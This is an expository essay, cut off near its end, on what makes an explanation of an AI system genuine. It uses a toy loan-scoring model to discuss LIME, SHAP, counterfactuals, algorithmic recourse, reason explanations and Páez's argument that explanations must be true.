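# What makes an explanation of an AI system genuine, and whether explainable AI should aim at causes or at usefulness

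## Explainable AI and the vocabulary of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a model produced a particular output. Those people may be engineers looking for a fault, doctors deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, or loan applicants whom a bank's model has turned down. The effort goes back to early advice-giving programs. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, applied written rules and included a question answerer that let physicians follow the reasoning behind its advice, as Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo recount in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024). Such a program could explain a recommendation by listing the rules it had applied, but most current models contain no written rules to list.

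Developers train these models from data instead. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) sets out the parts of supervised learning, a standard form of training. A dataset pairs inputs with their correct outputs, for instance past loan applications with whether the borrower repaid. The model has adjustable numbers, called parameters. An optimisation procedure changes the parameters until the model's outputs differ as little as possible from the correct ones, so nobody picks the individual values. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

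Such a model is usually called a "black box". Sometimes it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, but a harder kind of opacity remains even when anyone can inspect every parameter. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) traces this opacity to two sources. First, no person can hold millions of parameters in mind and reconstruct the calculation from them. Second, the parameters have no content of their own. A weight in a neural network is a number produced by training and does not stand for income or a symptom. Examining individual neurons does not help much either, because, as Barez and colleagues describe, they often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer.

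Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that someone who examined the training data and all the weights of a deep network would still not understand its specific decisions. That seems right if the person only reads the weights, but less clearly so if they can also experiment on them. Such experiments have since let researchers trace some behaviours to particular components, though usually incompletely. Simpler models can be opaque too. A reader cannot follow a weighted sum of thousands of inputs, even though each weight can be inspected.

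### A loan model and six applicants

It helps to have a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender's model receives two numbers about each applicant, yearly income and debt, both in thousands. It computes

score = income − 2 × debt

and approves the loan if the score is at least 20.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 15 | 10 | refused |
| Ben | 40 | 8 | 24 | approved |
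| Cleo | 55 | 15 | 25 | approved |
| Dan | 60 | 22 | 16 | refused |
| Eve | 35 | 12 | 11 | refused |
| Finn | 45 | 5 | 35 | approved |

Ana sees only the refusal, but the reader sees the whole model and can compare any account of the refusal with what the model actually computed. This comparison is seldom possible with real systems. There is typically no definitive standard against which to measure an explanation, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem.

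Philosophers of science call what someone wants explained the explanandum, and what explains it the explanans. Here the explanandum is the fact that the model refused Ana, and the explanans could be the scoring rule together with her income and debt. The terms come from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* adds that claims can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything, a view most later theories share. Its example is a bird guide's entry for a species, which describes the bird without explaining how it came to look that way. The table above is also accurate but explains none of the verdicts. A genuine explanation has to meet further conditions, whether or not it convinces anyone, and philosophers disagree about what those conditions are.

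A local explanation explains a single output, such as the model's refusal of Ana, while a global explanation explains the behaviour of the whole model. A local explanation may not carry over to the next case. "Her debt of 15 was too high" fits Ana's case, but the model approved Cleo, who has the same debt.

Explanations also differ in their source. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, distinguish transparent models, which serve as their own explanation, from post-hoc explainers, which are separate systems built on top of a model that people cannot read. The loan model is transparent. A concept bottleneck model is also readable by design, though more elaborate. It must pass its computation through concepts that people specified beforehand, such as "stable employment", and it loses accuracy if they omit a relevant one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box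 Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Most of the methods below are nevertheless post-hoc.

### What the methods produce

Feature attribution gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. It needs no access to the model's internals. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to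 do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

LIME's explanation for Ana would depend on whether it was fitted to the model's scores or to its verdicts. If LIME fitted a weighted sum to the scores of imaginary applicants with slightly different incomes and debts, it would recover the true weights, 1 and −2, because the score is itself a weighted sum. If it fitted the verdicts instead, and the imaginary applicants were close enough to Ana that the model refused them all, both weights would be zero.

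SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected output moves at each step, and averages those movements over every possible order. The contributions then add up exactly to the gap between the average output and the output in question. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, the whole procedure reduces to a short formula:

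contribution of an input = weight × (its value − its average value)

If the six applicants are the population, the average income is about 45.8, the average debt about 12.8 and the average score about 20.2. Ana's income contributes 1 × (40 − 45.8), or about −5.8, and her debt contributes −2 × (15 − 12.8), or about −4.3. The sum of these contributions is the difference between the average score and Ana's score of 10.

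Saliency maps do something similar for images. They colour each pixel by how sensitive the output is to a small change in it, as measured by the gradient. Barez and colleagues point out that such a map can highlight an influential region without showing how the model represents or uses what is there.

The gradient of the loan score is 1 for income and −2 for debt for all six applicants. By that measure debt matters more, but SHAP attributed more of Ana's low score to her income than to her debt. Both calculations are correct. The gradient measures how the score changes when income or debt rises by one thousand, while SHAP compares Ana with the average applicant. Someone who sees only the two rankings cannot tell that they measure different things.

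A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one so that people can interpret it instead. LIME builds a surrogate that approximates the model near one case, while a global surrogate approximates it across all cases. The rule "approve anyone whose debt is 10 or less" is a crude global surrogate for the loan model, since it reproduces five of the six verdicts but gets Cleo's wrong.

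Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is told that they were refused because their income was £30,000, and that they would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the closest possible world in which the result differs, which requires a measure of distance. Ana could reach a score of 20 with an income of 50, or with a debt of 10. If distance is the total amount changed, changing only the debt is the nearest option. If it is the straight-line distance on a graph of income against debt, the nearest option changes both, with income at 42 and debt at 11. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that giving several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what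 the person can change, will often be more helpful than giving one.

A language model can also write out reasons for its answers in ordinary prose, which reads more like a human explanation than a list of weights does. But this text is also an output of the model, and the reasons can be fluent even when the model reached its answer in some other way. Bove and colleagues count such prompted explanations among the methods that are not guaranteed to match the model.

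Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network by the variables and steps inside it. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. For instance, a researcher studying a network that had learned the loan rule from examples might suspect that one internal quantity carries "twice the debt". To test this, the researcher would feed in Ana's application and replace that quantity, 30, with Ben's value, 16. If the suspicion is right and nothing else in the network carries the same information, the score would rise to 24 and the refusal would become an approval.

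### Two questions about Ana's refusal

Suppose the lender writes to Ana that her income was too low. Ben has the same income and got his loan, while Dan has the highest income of the six and was refused. Still, the letter is not simply false, because an income of 50 would have been enough for Ana to get the loan. Now suppose the lender instead gives her short credit history as the reason. A bank might plausibly care about that, but credit history is not an input to the model. The two letters may be equally plausible, meaning equally convincing to Ana, but they differ in faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. This raises the question of what makes an explanation of Ana's refusal genuine, and whether faithfulness is sufficient or even necessary.

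The other question is what explanations should aim at. One answer is that they should aim at causes. On this view, a good explanation identifies what the output depends on, and a deeper explanation covers more cases. The rival answer is that explanations should aim to be useful to somebody. Wachter and colleagues start from the person affected, who may want to understand a decision, contest it, or know what to change before applying again, and they hold that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. That looks right for Ana, who can act on "reduce your debt to 10" without seeing the formula. But the advice works only because her debt affects the model's output, so the two aims are not simply opposed.

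### Three uses of "pragmatic"

People who think explainable AI should aim at usefulness often call their position pragmatic. The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

In philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of explanation is pragmatic if it cannot define explanation without mentioning the interests and beliefs of the people involved, or the context in which they ask. Bas van Fraassen's 1980 theory, the best-known example, treats explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts the two kinds of theory. On a non-pragmatic theory an explanation is the correct answer to a question, and on a pragmatic theory it is a good answer for someone to give to a particular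 audience. This is a stronger claim than that a physicist and a layperson find different things illuminating, which Hempel also accepted. It also differs from the everyday sense of "pragmatic" as practically useful. James Woodward's causal theory ties explanation to the practical goals of manipulation and control, but it does not make the correctness of an explanation depend on the audience.

The word can also name the design aim of building explanations around what a given user needs to understand or do. This is the sense that matters for Páez. He observes that a doctor or parole officer using a model is not supposed to become a computer scientist, and he agrees with the complaint that researchers tend to build explanatory models for themselves. He holds that van Fraassen's theory of explanation lacks any sort of objectivity, so his "pragmatic turn" should not be read as support for it.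 He proposes to make understanding, instead of explanation, the goal of XAI.

The newest use refers to a research strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the problems it expects with future ones, and it tries the simplest method first, even if that means just prompting the model. The strategy implies no theory of explanation, and its users are mostly researchers, not people like Ana. From the causal side, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task is informative only if the proxy picks out structure in the model that still matters beyond the cases tested. For example,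 the rule "approve anyone whose debt is 10 or less" would score five out of five if tested on every applicant except Cleo, even though it fails for her.

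## What is being explained, and what has to explain it

To judge an account of Ana's refusal, we have to know exactly what it is meant to explain. In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), the philosopher Juan Durán proposes that a genuine scientific explanation in AI consists of an explanandum (what is being explained), an explanans (what explains it) and an explanatory relation that links the two. He stays neutral about which theory of explanation should supply that relation. He then discusses pragmatics, meaning who receives the explanation and in what context, and finally measures of explanatory power and human involvement, which he groups under the name Meaningful Human Explanation.

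Readers can easily overlook the relation because they tend to supply it themselves. Given the scoring rule, an income of 40 and a debt of 15, anyone can work out that Ana scores 10 and that the model must refuse her. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) uses the label "epistemic" for accounts that treat an explanation as an argument of this kind, which derives the explanandum from the explanans. But some derivations don't explain their conclusions. For example, one can derive from the refusal and the debt of 15 that Ana's income is below 50, but the refusal does not explain why she earns so little. Ontic accounts rule out this backwards derivation because they connect an event, through general laws, to the conditions that preceded it. Because Durán's structure is neutral between theories of explanation, it requires authors to state a relation but cannot settle whether they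 have stated the right sort, which only a theory of explanation can do.

*A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) adopts a finer division from Overton, in which an explanans or an explanandum can be data, an entity, a kind, a model or a theory. Ana's refusal is a datum, and the scoring rule that explains it is a model. Labelling the explanans and explanandum this way makes it harder to move unnoticed from a fact about Ana to a claim about indebted borrowers in general.

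An explanation can have the right structure and still be a poor one to give someone. *The Epistemology of Explainable AI* (Mattioli 2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's list of ways to explain badly. The information may be false (philosophers disagree about whether that disqualifies it outright), or true but too weak to rule out much. The speaker may have no grounds for it. The listener may already know it, have asked about something else, or still hold an old misconception afterwards. Most of these faults concern the listener, which is why Durán treats the pragmatics separately. The full derivation of Ana's score would have every part of the structure, but the analyst who wrote the rule would learn nothing new from it.

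### Classifications offered as explanations

One of Durán's main objections to existing work is that people have long interpreted classifications as explanations, when the two should be kept apart. A classification puts something in a group, such as when a mole is labeled malignant or an applicant a bad risk. Few people would mistake such a label for an explanation of itself. The objection is stronger against the outputs of explanation methods, because many of those are classifications too.

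Suppose a model labels a photograph of a mole malignant, and a saliency map highlights the mole's edge. The map shows only which pixels matter more to the output and which matter less. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, observes that viewers tend to describe the highlighted area in their own concepts. For example, they see a shovel where the model may have responded to a colour, a shape or some more complex combination. A doctor who reads the map as "irregular border, therefore malignant" has supplied both the explanans and the relation herself, so Durán's charge seems right in this case.

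The map may still correctly show something more limited, namely where in the image a change would affect the output. Durán and Jongsma argue that a user has no good reason to believe an explanation tool's picture of a model until the tool is itself transparent, so the problem only moves from the model to the tool. Buijsman replies that explainability tools are mostly not opaque, and that heatmaps correctly represent part of the model's behaviour. The second claim is probably too generous to heatmaps as a class. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) cites evidence that such maps can be poor guides to the features behind a prediction.

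A list of feature weights does better, at least for the loan model. The weights 1 and −2 are the rule the model uses to score applicants, and together with Ana's two figures and the threshold of 20, they are enough to derive the refusal. SHAP's two numbers for Ana explain why she scored below the average applicant, but they do not by themselves explain why the model refused her. If the lender had set the threshold at 5, SHAP would have produced the same two numbers for her score, but the model would have approved her. Someone who receives only those two numbers, with no account of how they arise, has little more than a ranking of inputs.

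Surrogate models are the most literal case of Durán's complaint, since a surrogate for a classifier is often just a second classifier. For example, the surrogate rule approves any debt of 10 or less, though the loan model never checks debt by itself. Mattioli points out that knowing a black box's inputs and outputs is not the same as knowing its inner workings, and that someone has to justify treating the simple model as an explanation of the complex one. Formal methods narrow this gap by proving statements about the original model, such as that with a debt of 15, every income below 50 leads to refusal. That statement is also a sorting rule, but it has been proven to hold for the model, while the debt rule is supported by agreement with the model on five cases out of six.

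So the charge applies to many outputs as users receive them, but not to whole methods. *Explainable Medical AI* (2025) describes a related imbalance in the technical literature, which has given a lot of attention to how-explanations but much less to why an algorithm recommends a particular drug dose or classifies a mole as malignant.

### One output, the whole model, or the world

"Why was it refused?" sounds like one question, but at least three different things could be the explanandum.

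| What needs explaining | Example | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The model refused Ana | The scoring rule, the threshold, her income and her debt |
| The whole model | Debt counts twice as heavily as income | The training data and procedure, if the lender trained the model |
| A phenomenon in the world | Some borrowers fail to repay | Job losses, illness, household budgets |

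The scoring rule explains why the model refused Ana, but for someone asking about the whole model, the rule is what needs explaining. For someone asking about borrowers, it is at most a clue. The explanandum therefore has to be settled first. Suppose Ana asks why the model turned her down, and the lender answers that people with heavy debts often default. That may be true, and it might explain why the lender wanted a rule about debt. But it would be just as true if the model ignored debt, so by itself it cannot explain the refusal.

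Yao (2021) makes the same point about the field as a whole in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. People ask for "explanations" when they want to expose a model's inner mechanisms, make an output understandable, form stable generalisations about a model, or justify using it at all. Each kind of explanation has its own criteria of success, so an explanation can fail by a standard it was never meant to meet.

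Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow sense of explainable AI, which covers only explanations of the AI itself, from a broad sense, which also covers attempts to learn from a model about whatever produced the data. The two are easy to confuse because LIME can serve either purpose. LIME exposed a fault in the newsgroup classifier when it showed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting". Reading the same list of words as a finding about atheists would have led to a false conclusion.

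### True of the model, useless as advice

The lender now writes to Ana that she would have got the loan if she had earned 10 more. She takes a second job and her income rises to 50. The job is across town, so she borrows 5 for a car, and her debt rises to 20. She applies again, and her score is

50 − 2 × 20 = 10

which is exactly what it was before. The model refuses her again.

Nothing in the lender's letter was false. But the counterfactual described a change in Ana's income while her debt stayed at 15, and she could not make that change by taking this job. In Woodward's terms, roughly, the job was not an intervention on her income, because it also affected the score through the car loan.

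Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing their situation. Wachter and colleagues look for the nearest set of inputs that gives a different decision, while Karimi and colleagues look for the set of actions that would get one with the least effort. They write equations for how a person's features depend on one another, treat each action as an intervention on those equations, calculate how it changes the other features, and then apply the model to the resulting features.

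This error can make the recommended change too large or too small. In their example, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. With savings held fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a rise to $85,000 is enough because it also adds $3,000 in savings, so the ordinary counterfactual overstates the raise needed. Ana's counterfactual understates the increase she needs. If the second job brings the car loan with it, her income must reach 60, so the job has to pay 20. Repaying 5 of her original debt from savings would have worked without the second job, provided it did not change her income.

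This kind of advice requires more knowledge than a counterfactual. The lender would need to know how jobs, cars and debts are connected in Ana's life, which it usually does not. Another remedy is to give her the scoring rule. The rule does not mention cars, but Ana knows about the car and could have calculated her score before she took the job. Either way, useful advice required causal information that the letter lacked, and that information was about Ana's circumstances rather than the model.

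### When a model teaches something about the world

The loan model is also connected to the world through what its score is supposed to indicate. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for doubt about such a connection. As Boge and Mosig quote her, it concerns the amount, kind and quality of the evidence that ties a model to its target phenomenon. She argues that link uncertainty, not opacity, may stop people from understanding a phenomenon with a model. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Its implementation on a computer seems irrelevant, as long as evidence connects its inputs and outputs to how people choose where to live.

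The loan model shows that transparency is not enough. Its formula fits on one line, but nothing said so far gives any reason to think that people who score below 20 repay less often. Whether a strong link is enough without transparency is a harder question. Boge and Mosig's counterexample is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins from their amino acid sequences. It had a strong link to a large body of good evidence and succeeded at a problem scientists had been unable to solve for half a century, but it did not thereby explain why proteins fold as they do. Räz and Beisbart, in a reply to Sullivan that Boge and Mosig largely accept, grant that scientists can gain a broad grasp of a subject directly from such a model's outputs, but deny that this is explanatory understanding.

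Räz and Beisbart think scientists also need to know which features a network picks up on and how it combines them. Boge and Mosig think that the features are what matter, and that scientists can discover them without learning how the network works. Particle physicists have done this. They gave a network extra inputs calculated from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. In other work, they statistically removed such information from the data, and performance collapsed. The network had evidently been extracting the information on its own, but neither experiment showed how it stored or used that information.

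A list of features is still not an explanation of anything in the world. Boge and Mosig argue that it can help produce one if researchers combine it with background knowledge, form a hypothesis about the phenomenon, and test that hypothesis on evidence beyond the model's original data. Their example is scurvy. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it less effective, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute. Only the identification of vitamin C explained the failures. Like the lender's advice to Ana, "Lemons cure scurvy" was true only under conditions that nobody had stated.

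To say what a test should achieve, Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of explanatory power from Schupbach and Sprenger. For a hypothesis H and new evidence E, with all earlier evidence taken as given, it is

power = [P(H if E) − P(H if not E)] / [P(H if E) + P(H if not E)]

where P stands for probability. It runs from 1, when H explains E perfectly, through 0, when H is irrelevant to E, down to −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E. A good test is one where the favoured hypothesis scores near 1 and its rival near −1.

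One of their cases shows how this works. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tumours, and an activation map highlighted regions that might have been cancerous tissue or merely bright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and that a chemical stain would mark the same regions as tumour with probability 0.9 if they are cancerous and 0.1 if they are only bright. If the stain matches, the probability of cancerous tissue rises to 0.9, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.1. The cancer hypothesis therefore has a power of 0.8 to explain a match, and the brightness hypothesis has a power of −0.8. The researchers did run a staining experiment, which supported the tumour reading and gave them more evidence than they could have got by inspecting the original image again.

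Even so, Boge and Mosig count this as understanding of the model, because the test confirmed the model's grounds for a prediction and not an unknown fact about cancer. They are also cautious about a study by Wagner and colleagues, whose network detected tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair. The network's heatmaps highlighted mucinous tissue, which biologists had already linked to the defect. Existing theory provided almost all of the explanation, and the maps yielded no new prediction that could have turned out wrong.

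Boge and Mosig's best case comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from those that act on one, and used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that most influenced the predictions. In several compounds, the highlighted atoms formed caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, a strong sign that they were relying on it. A literature search then found a separate class of caffeine derivatives that act on two targets, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection between caffeine and dual-target behaviour was the only reasonable explanation left.

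That is too strong. The misclassified compounds show that caffeine does not guarantee dual-target behaviour, at least as the dataset records it, and finding a supporting class of molecules in the literature is a weaker test than predicting the result of a new experiment. Boge and Mosig describe better tests: altering the caffeine structure to see whether the behaviour persists, or comparing large and varied groups of compounds with and without that structure. Still, the case supports their more modest claim that an explanation method can contribute to a testable hypothesis about the world, though the Shapley values had to be supplemented with chemical knowledge and further evidence.

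### Causes, reasons and justifications

Asking why a single decision was made can mean asking for a cause, a reason or a justification. A cause of a decision is something that brought it about. A reason, in the sense that matters here, is a consideration that moved someone to decide as they did. A justification is what makes a decision a good one. The causes of Ana's refusal include her debt and the weight of −2. The lender's managers' reason for adopting the model may have been that they believed debt leads to default and wanted fewer defaults. Whether they were justified depends on the evidence for that belief and on whether the rule treats people fairly.

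The cause of a decision may not justify it. Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a company whose automated hiring system ranks an applicant called April last, and the decisive factor is perhaps that she is a Black woman. A method that revealed this would identify a cause that condemns the decision. Their main concern is that nobody may be responsible for excluding her. They propose keeping a human in the loop and giving that person reason explanations, because someone with a suitable explanation of the recommendation could bear direct responsibility for acting on it. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, takes the case to show that the ultimate aim in such settings is to locate responsibility, and that explanation is only a means to it.

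Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends reason-like explanations on different grounds. People normally justify decisions, including high-stakes official ones, in terms of beliefs and desires. Zerilli draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, whatever its circuits are doing. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough for people to assess whether an automated decision was justified, provided it also lets them track the system's behaviour. The explanation does not have to be complete or even realistic.

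Suppose someone says that the loan model "thought Ana's debts were heavy for her income and wanted to avoid a default". If "heavy" means more than 30% of income, this account gives the right verdict for all six applicants, although the model computes no such ratio. But it would wrongly predict a refusal for an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 35, who scores 30 and gets the loan. So an account can predict behaviour well in familiar cases without being faithful, and its users may not learn where it fails until it misleads them.

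Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the idea that explainable AI methods reveal a model's reasons, which he says is defended by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues. He considers the two main families of views about reason explanations. On the first, reasons consist in an agent's causal or dispositional states. Black-box models have such states, but it is unclear how these could ground the normative attitudes that go with having a reason, such as taking something to count in favour of a decision. On the second, a reason explanation presents a decision in a positive light from the decider's own perspective. The decider must have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decider thought debt mattered so much. Graff holds that black-box models and the methods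 for explaining them do not meet these conditions. He would call the methods' outputs causal explanations, and he warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on the systems too much.

Graff and Zerilli disagree less than they seem to. Zerilli has already given up realism, so the fact that the loan model does not literally want anything is only a weak objection to him. Follow-up questions are a more serious problem. If Ana asks why debt counts double, the sentence about heavy debts doesn't explain why, and an invented answer would not describe anyone's thinking. The lender's staff might be able to answer her. That favours a version of the proposal by Baum and colleagues in which the explanation informs a person, who makes the decision for their own reasons and can be asked about them.

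*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that AI decisions are more opaque than human ones, because people often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they give, which makes those reasons more reliable as reports. A loan officer who tells Ana that debt was decisive has some motive to treat the next applicant the same way, whereas generating a sentence about a loan model has no such effect on the model's later decisions. The paper is responding to a common defence of reason-giving explanations for AI, which holds that human decisions are opaque too and that we accept people's stated reasons without a full causal account of their brains.

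Buijsman discusses a puzzle about justification. Robbins argues that an explanation helps someone assess a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that they could then program those considerations in directly instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise a good decision without being able to write rules for making one, as with good driving. That seems right, so explanations can still help people assess decisions they couldn't have written rules for.

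But Boge, following Durán and Formanek, notes that extensive testing may be enough to justify trust in a model's outputs even if its workings remain opaque. Koskinen denies that explanation methods can supply reasons fit for public justification. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, says they can, and adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in entirely human empirical science. For the lender, a record of thousands of past loans might show that low scorers default more often, and so justify using the model in general. April's case shows why this would not settle every complaint. A system can predict well on average and still reject someone on grounds that no one could defend to them.

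## Whether an explanation has to be true

The lender's letter falsely attributed Ana's refusal to her short credit history. Traditional theories in the philosophy of science require explanations to be factive, which means that both the explanandum (what is being explained) and the explanans (what explains it) must be true. Although the model did refuse Ana, the letter doesn't count as an explanation on these theories because its explanans is false.

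Carl Hempel's theory requires an explanation to be true, and Páez repeats the usual argument that anyone who drops this condition has to accept that some abandoned theories gave genuine explanations. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. This accounted for a good deal, including why a candle in a sealed jar goes out (the air inside can absorb no more phlogiston). But phlogiston does not exist, so it cannot be why anything burns. Ptolemy's astronomy likewise predicted where the planets would appear, but it wrongly put the earth at the centre, so it did not explain why they appear there.

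### Páez's argument against explaining opaque models

Páez turned this condition against explainable AI in 2019. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A genuine explanation is true.
2. Nobody can reach a true explanation of an output without access to the model's inner workings, or to the complete causes or probabilities behind the output.
3. Opaque models block that access.
4. So nobody can genuinely explain the outputs of an opaque model.
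5. Understanding, unlike explanation, can rest partly on falsehoods.
6. So explainable AI should aim at understanding instead.

He uses "understanding" to mean, roughly, being able to reason about the model and use it successfully. His argument covers only models that are plainly black boxes, such as deep neural networks. He accepts that we can truthfully explain such a model's general design and purpose, but denies that this explains a particular decision.

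Páez supports the claim about blocked access by citing the millions of interdependent values inside a network and the randomness that developers introduce when they select data, train and evaluate. Randomness is a weak reason because, although chance during training affects which model the lender ends up with, that model normally gives Ana's figures the same score every time. (A language model often picks its words partly at random, but developers can record the random numbers too.) Páez himself remarks in *Axe the X in XAI*, a later chapter that restates the argument, that a trained network "does not behave stochastically". The argument therefore depends mostly on complexity.

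The claim that explanations must be true is also a problem for Páez. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. This person does not understand why the house burned down, which suggests that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

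But it would be just as odd to say that the engineer cannot explain it. If explanations can tolerate that much falsehood, the first step of Páez's argument is too strict, and the conclusion about opaque models doesn't follow. If they can't, engineers who use Newton's theory explain nothing, and machine learning is no worse off than bridge building. The two cases differ, though. No vandals came to the house, but the girder that the engineer blames may really have been overloaded, and Newton's theory gives the forces on it far more precisely than anyone needs. A sensible truth condition would reject the explanation that cites vandals and accept the engineer's.

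### Whether a list of weights explains anything

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject Páez's conclusion. They hold that making something more complex never makes it less explainable, and defend this for four standard theories of explanation. The clearest case is Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which one explains an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one general law. Suppose a steel bearing moves across a table. The law is that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, and the particular fact is that someone has brought a magnet close. One could replace that law with several more detailed ones and add the starting distance and the friction. The explanation would be harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation, because the movement could still be deduced from true premises.

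They apply this to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It has 18 layers, its developers trained it on about 41,000 images, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. To explain one classification, they would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category. The classification then follows by calculation. The reader can explain the lender's model's result for Ana in the same way, using two weights and a threshold, and the explanation would have the same form if the model had two million weights.

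They admit that hardly anyone could understand such a list. But they think that people who call complex models unexplainable have confused explanation with understanding. They rely on accounts of understanding in which a person has to be able to explain something to understand it, but can explain it without understanding it. They think complex models need "interpretation", which means making an explanation easier to understand, for example by restricting it to fewer cases or by approximating it.

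Páez replies that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means the causes of an output, whether or not anyone can describe them, and false if it means that someone can always write a true description. The charge of triviality fails because Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the first reading. They say that they are concerned with the explanatory texts researchers actually give, and that people who call for explainable AI are not asking merely for causes to exist. So the question is whether anyone can write a true description of a network.

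Páez argues that even a true list of weights would not meet Hempel's standard. Hempel required general laws, and said that a summary of finitely many particular facts does not qualify. For Páez, a trained model is a collection of particular facts, custom-made for one purpose. A strict reading of Hempel supports him, since "this lender's model counts debt double" is a statement about one particular thing. But the scoring rule does more than summarize six past verdicts, because it also determines the result for people who have not yet applied. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Páez himself likens models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many inputs. Hempel's demand itself seems doubtful, because it would also rule out explaining why a pocket calculator shows 10 by citing its circuits and the keys someone pressed.

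Páez similarly objects to causal accounts of networks because the steps inside are mathematical operations, not causes. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman agrees that a model is strictly speaking a mathematical object, but points out that its output still depends on its input and internal parameters, so changing either could change the output. Páez himself thinks that theories based on this kind of dependence suit machine learning better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose.

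### Parameters that data cannot pin down

The remaining reply is Páez's argument that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using, so nobody can know that a description of them is true. It would be decisive if it worked. He relies on a standard textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, who call a model identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Many neural networks are not identifiable, so Páez concludes that we cannot tell which of many equivalent models produced a given output.

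A small example shows what is right in this. Suppose the lender's model calculates an intermediate quantity, h, on the way to the score. It could do so in either of these ways:

Version A: h = 2 × debt, and score = income − h

Version B: h = debt, and score = income − 2 × h

Both versions give every possible applicant the same score, so no amount of data about applicants and their scores could show which one the lender uses.

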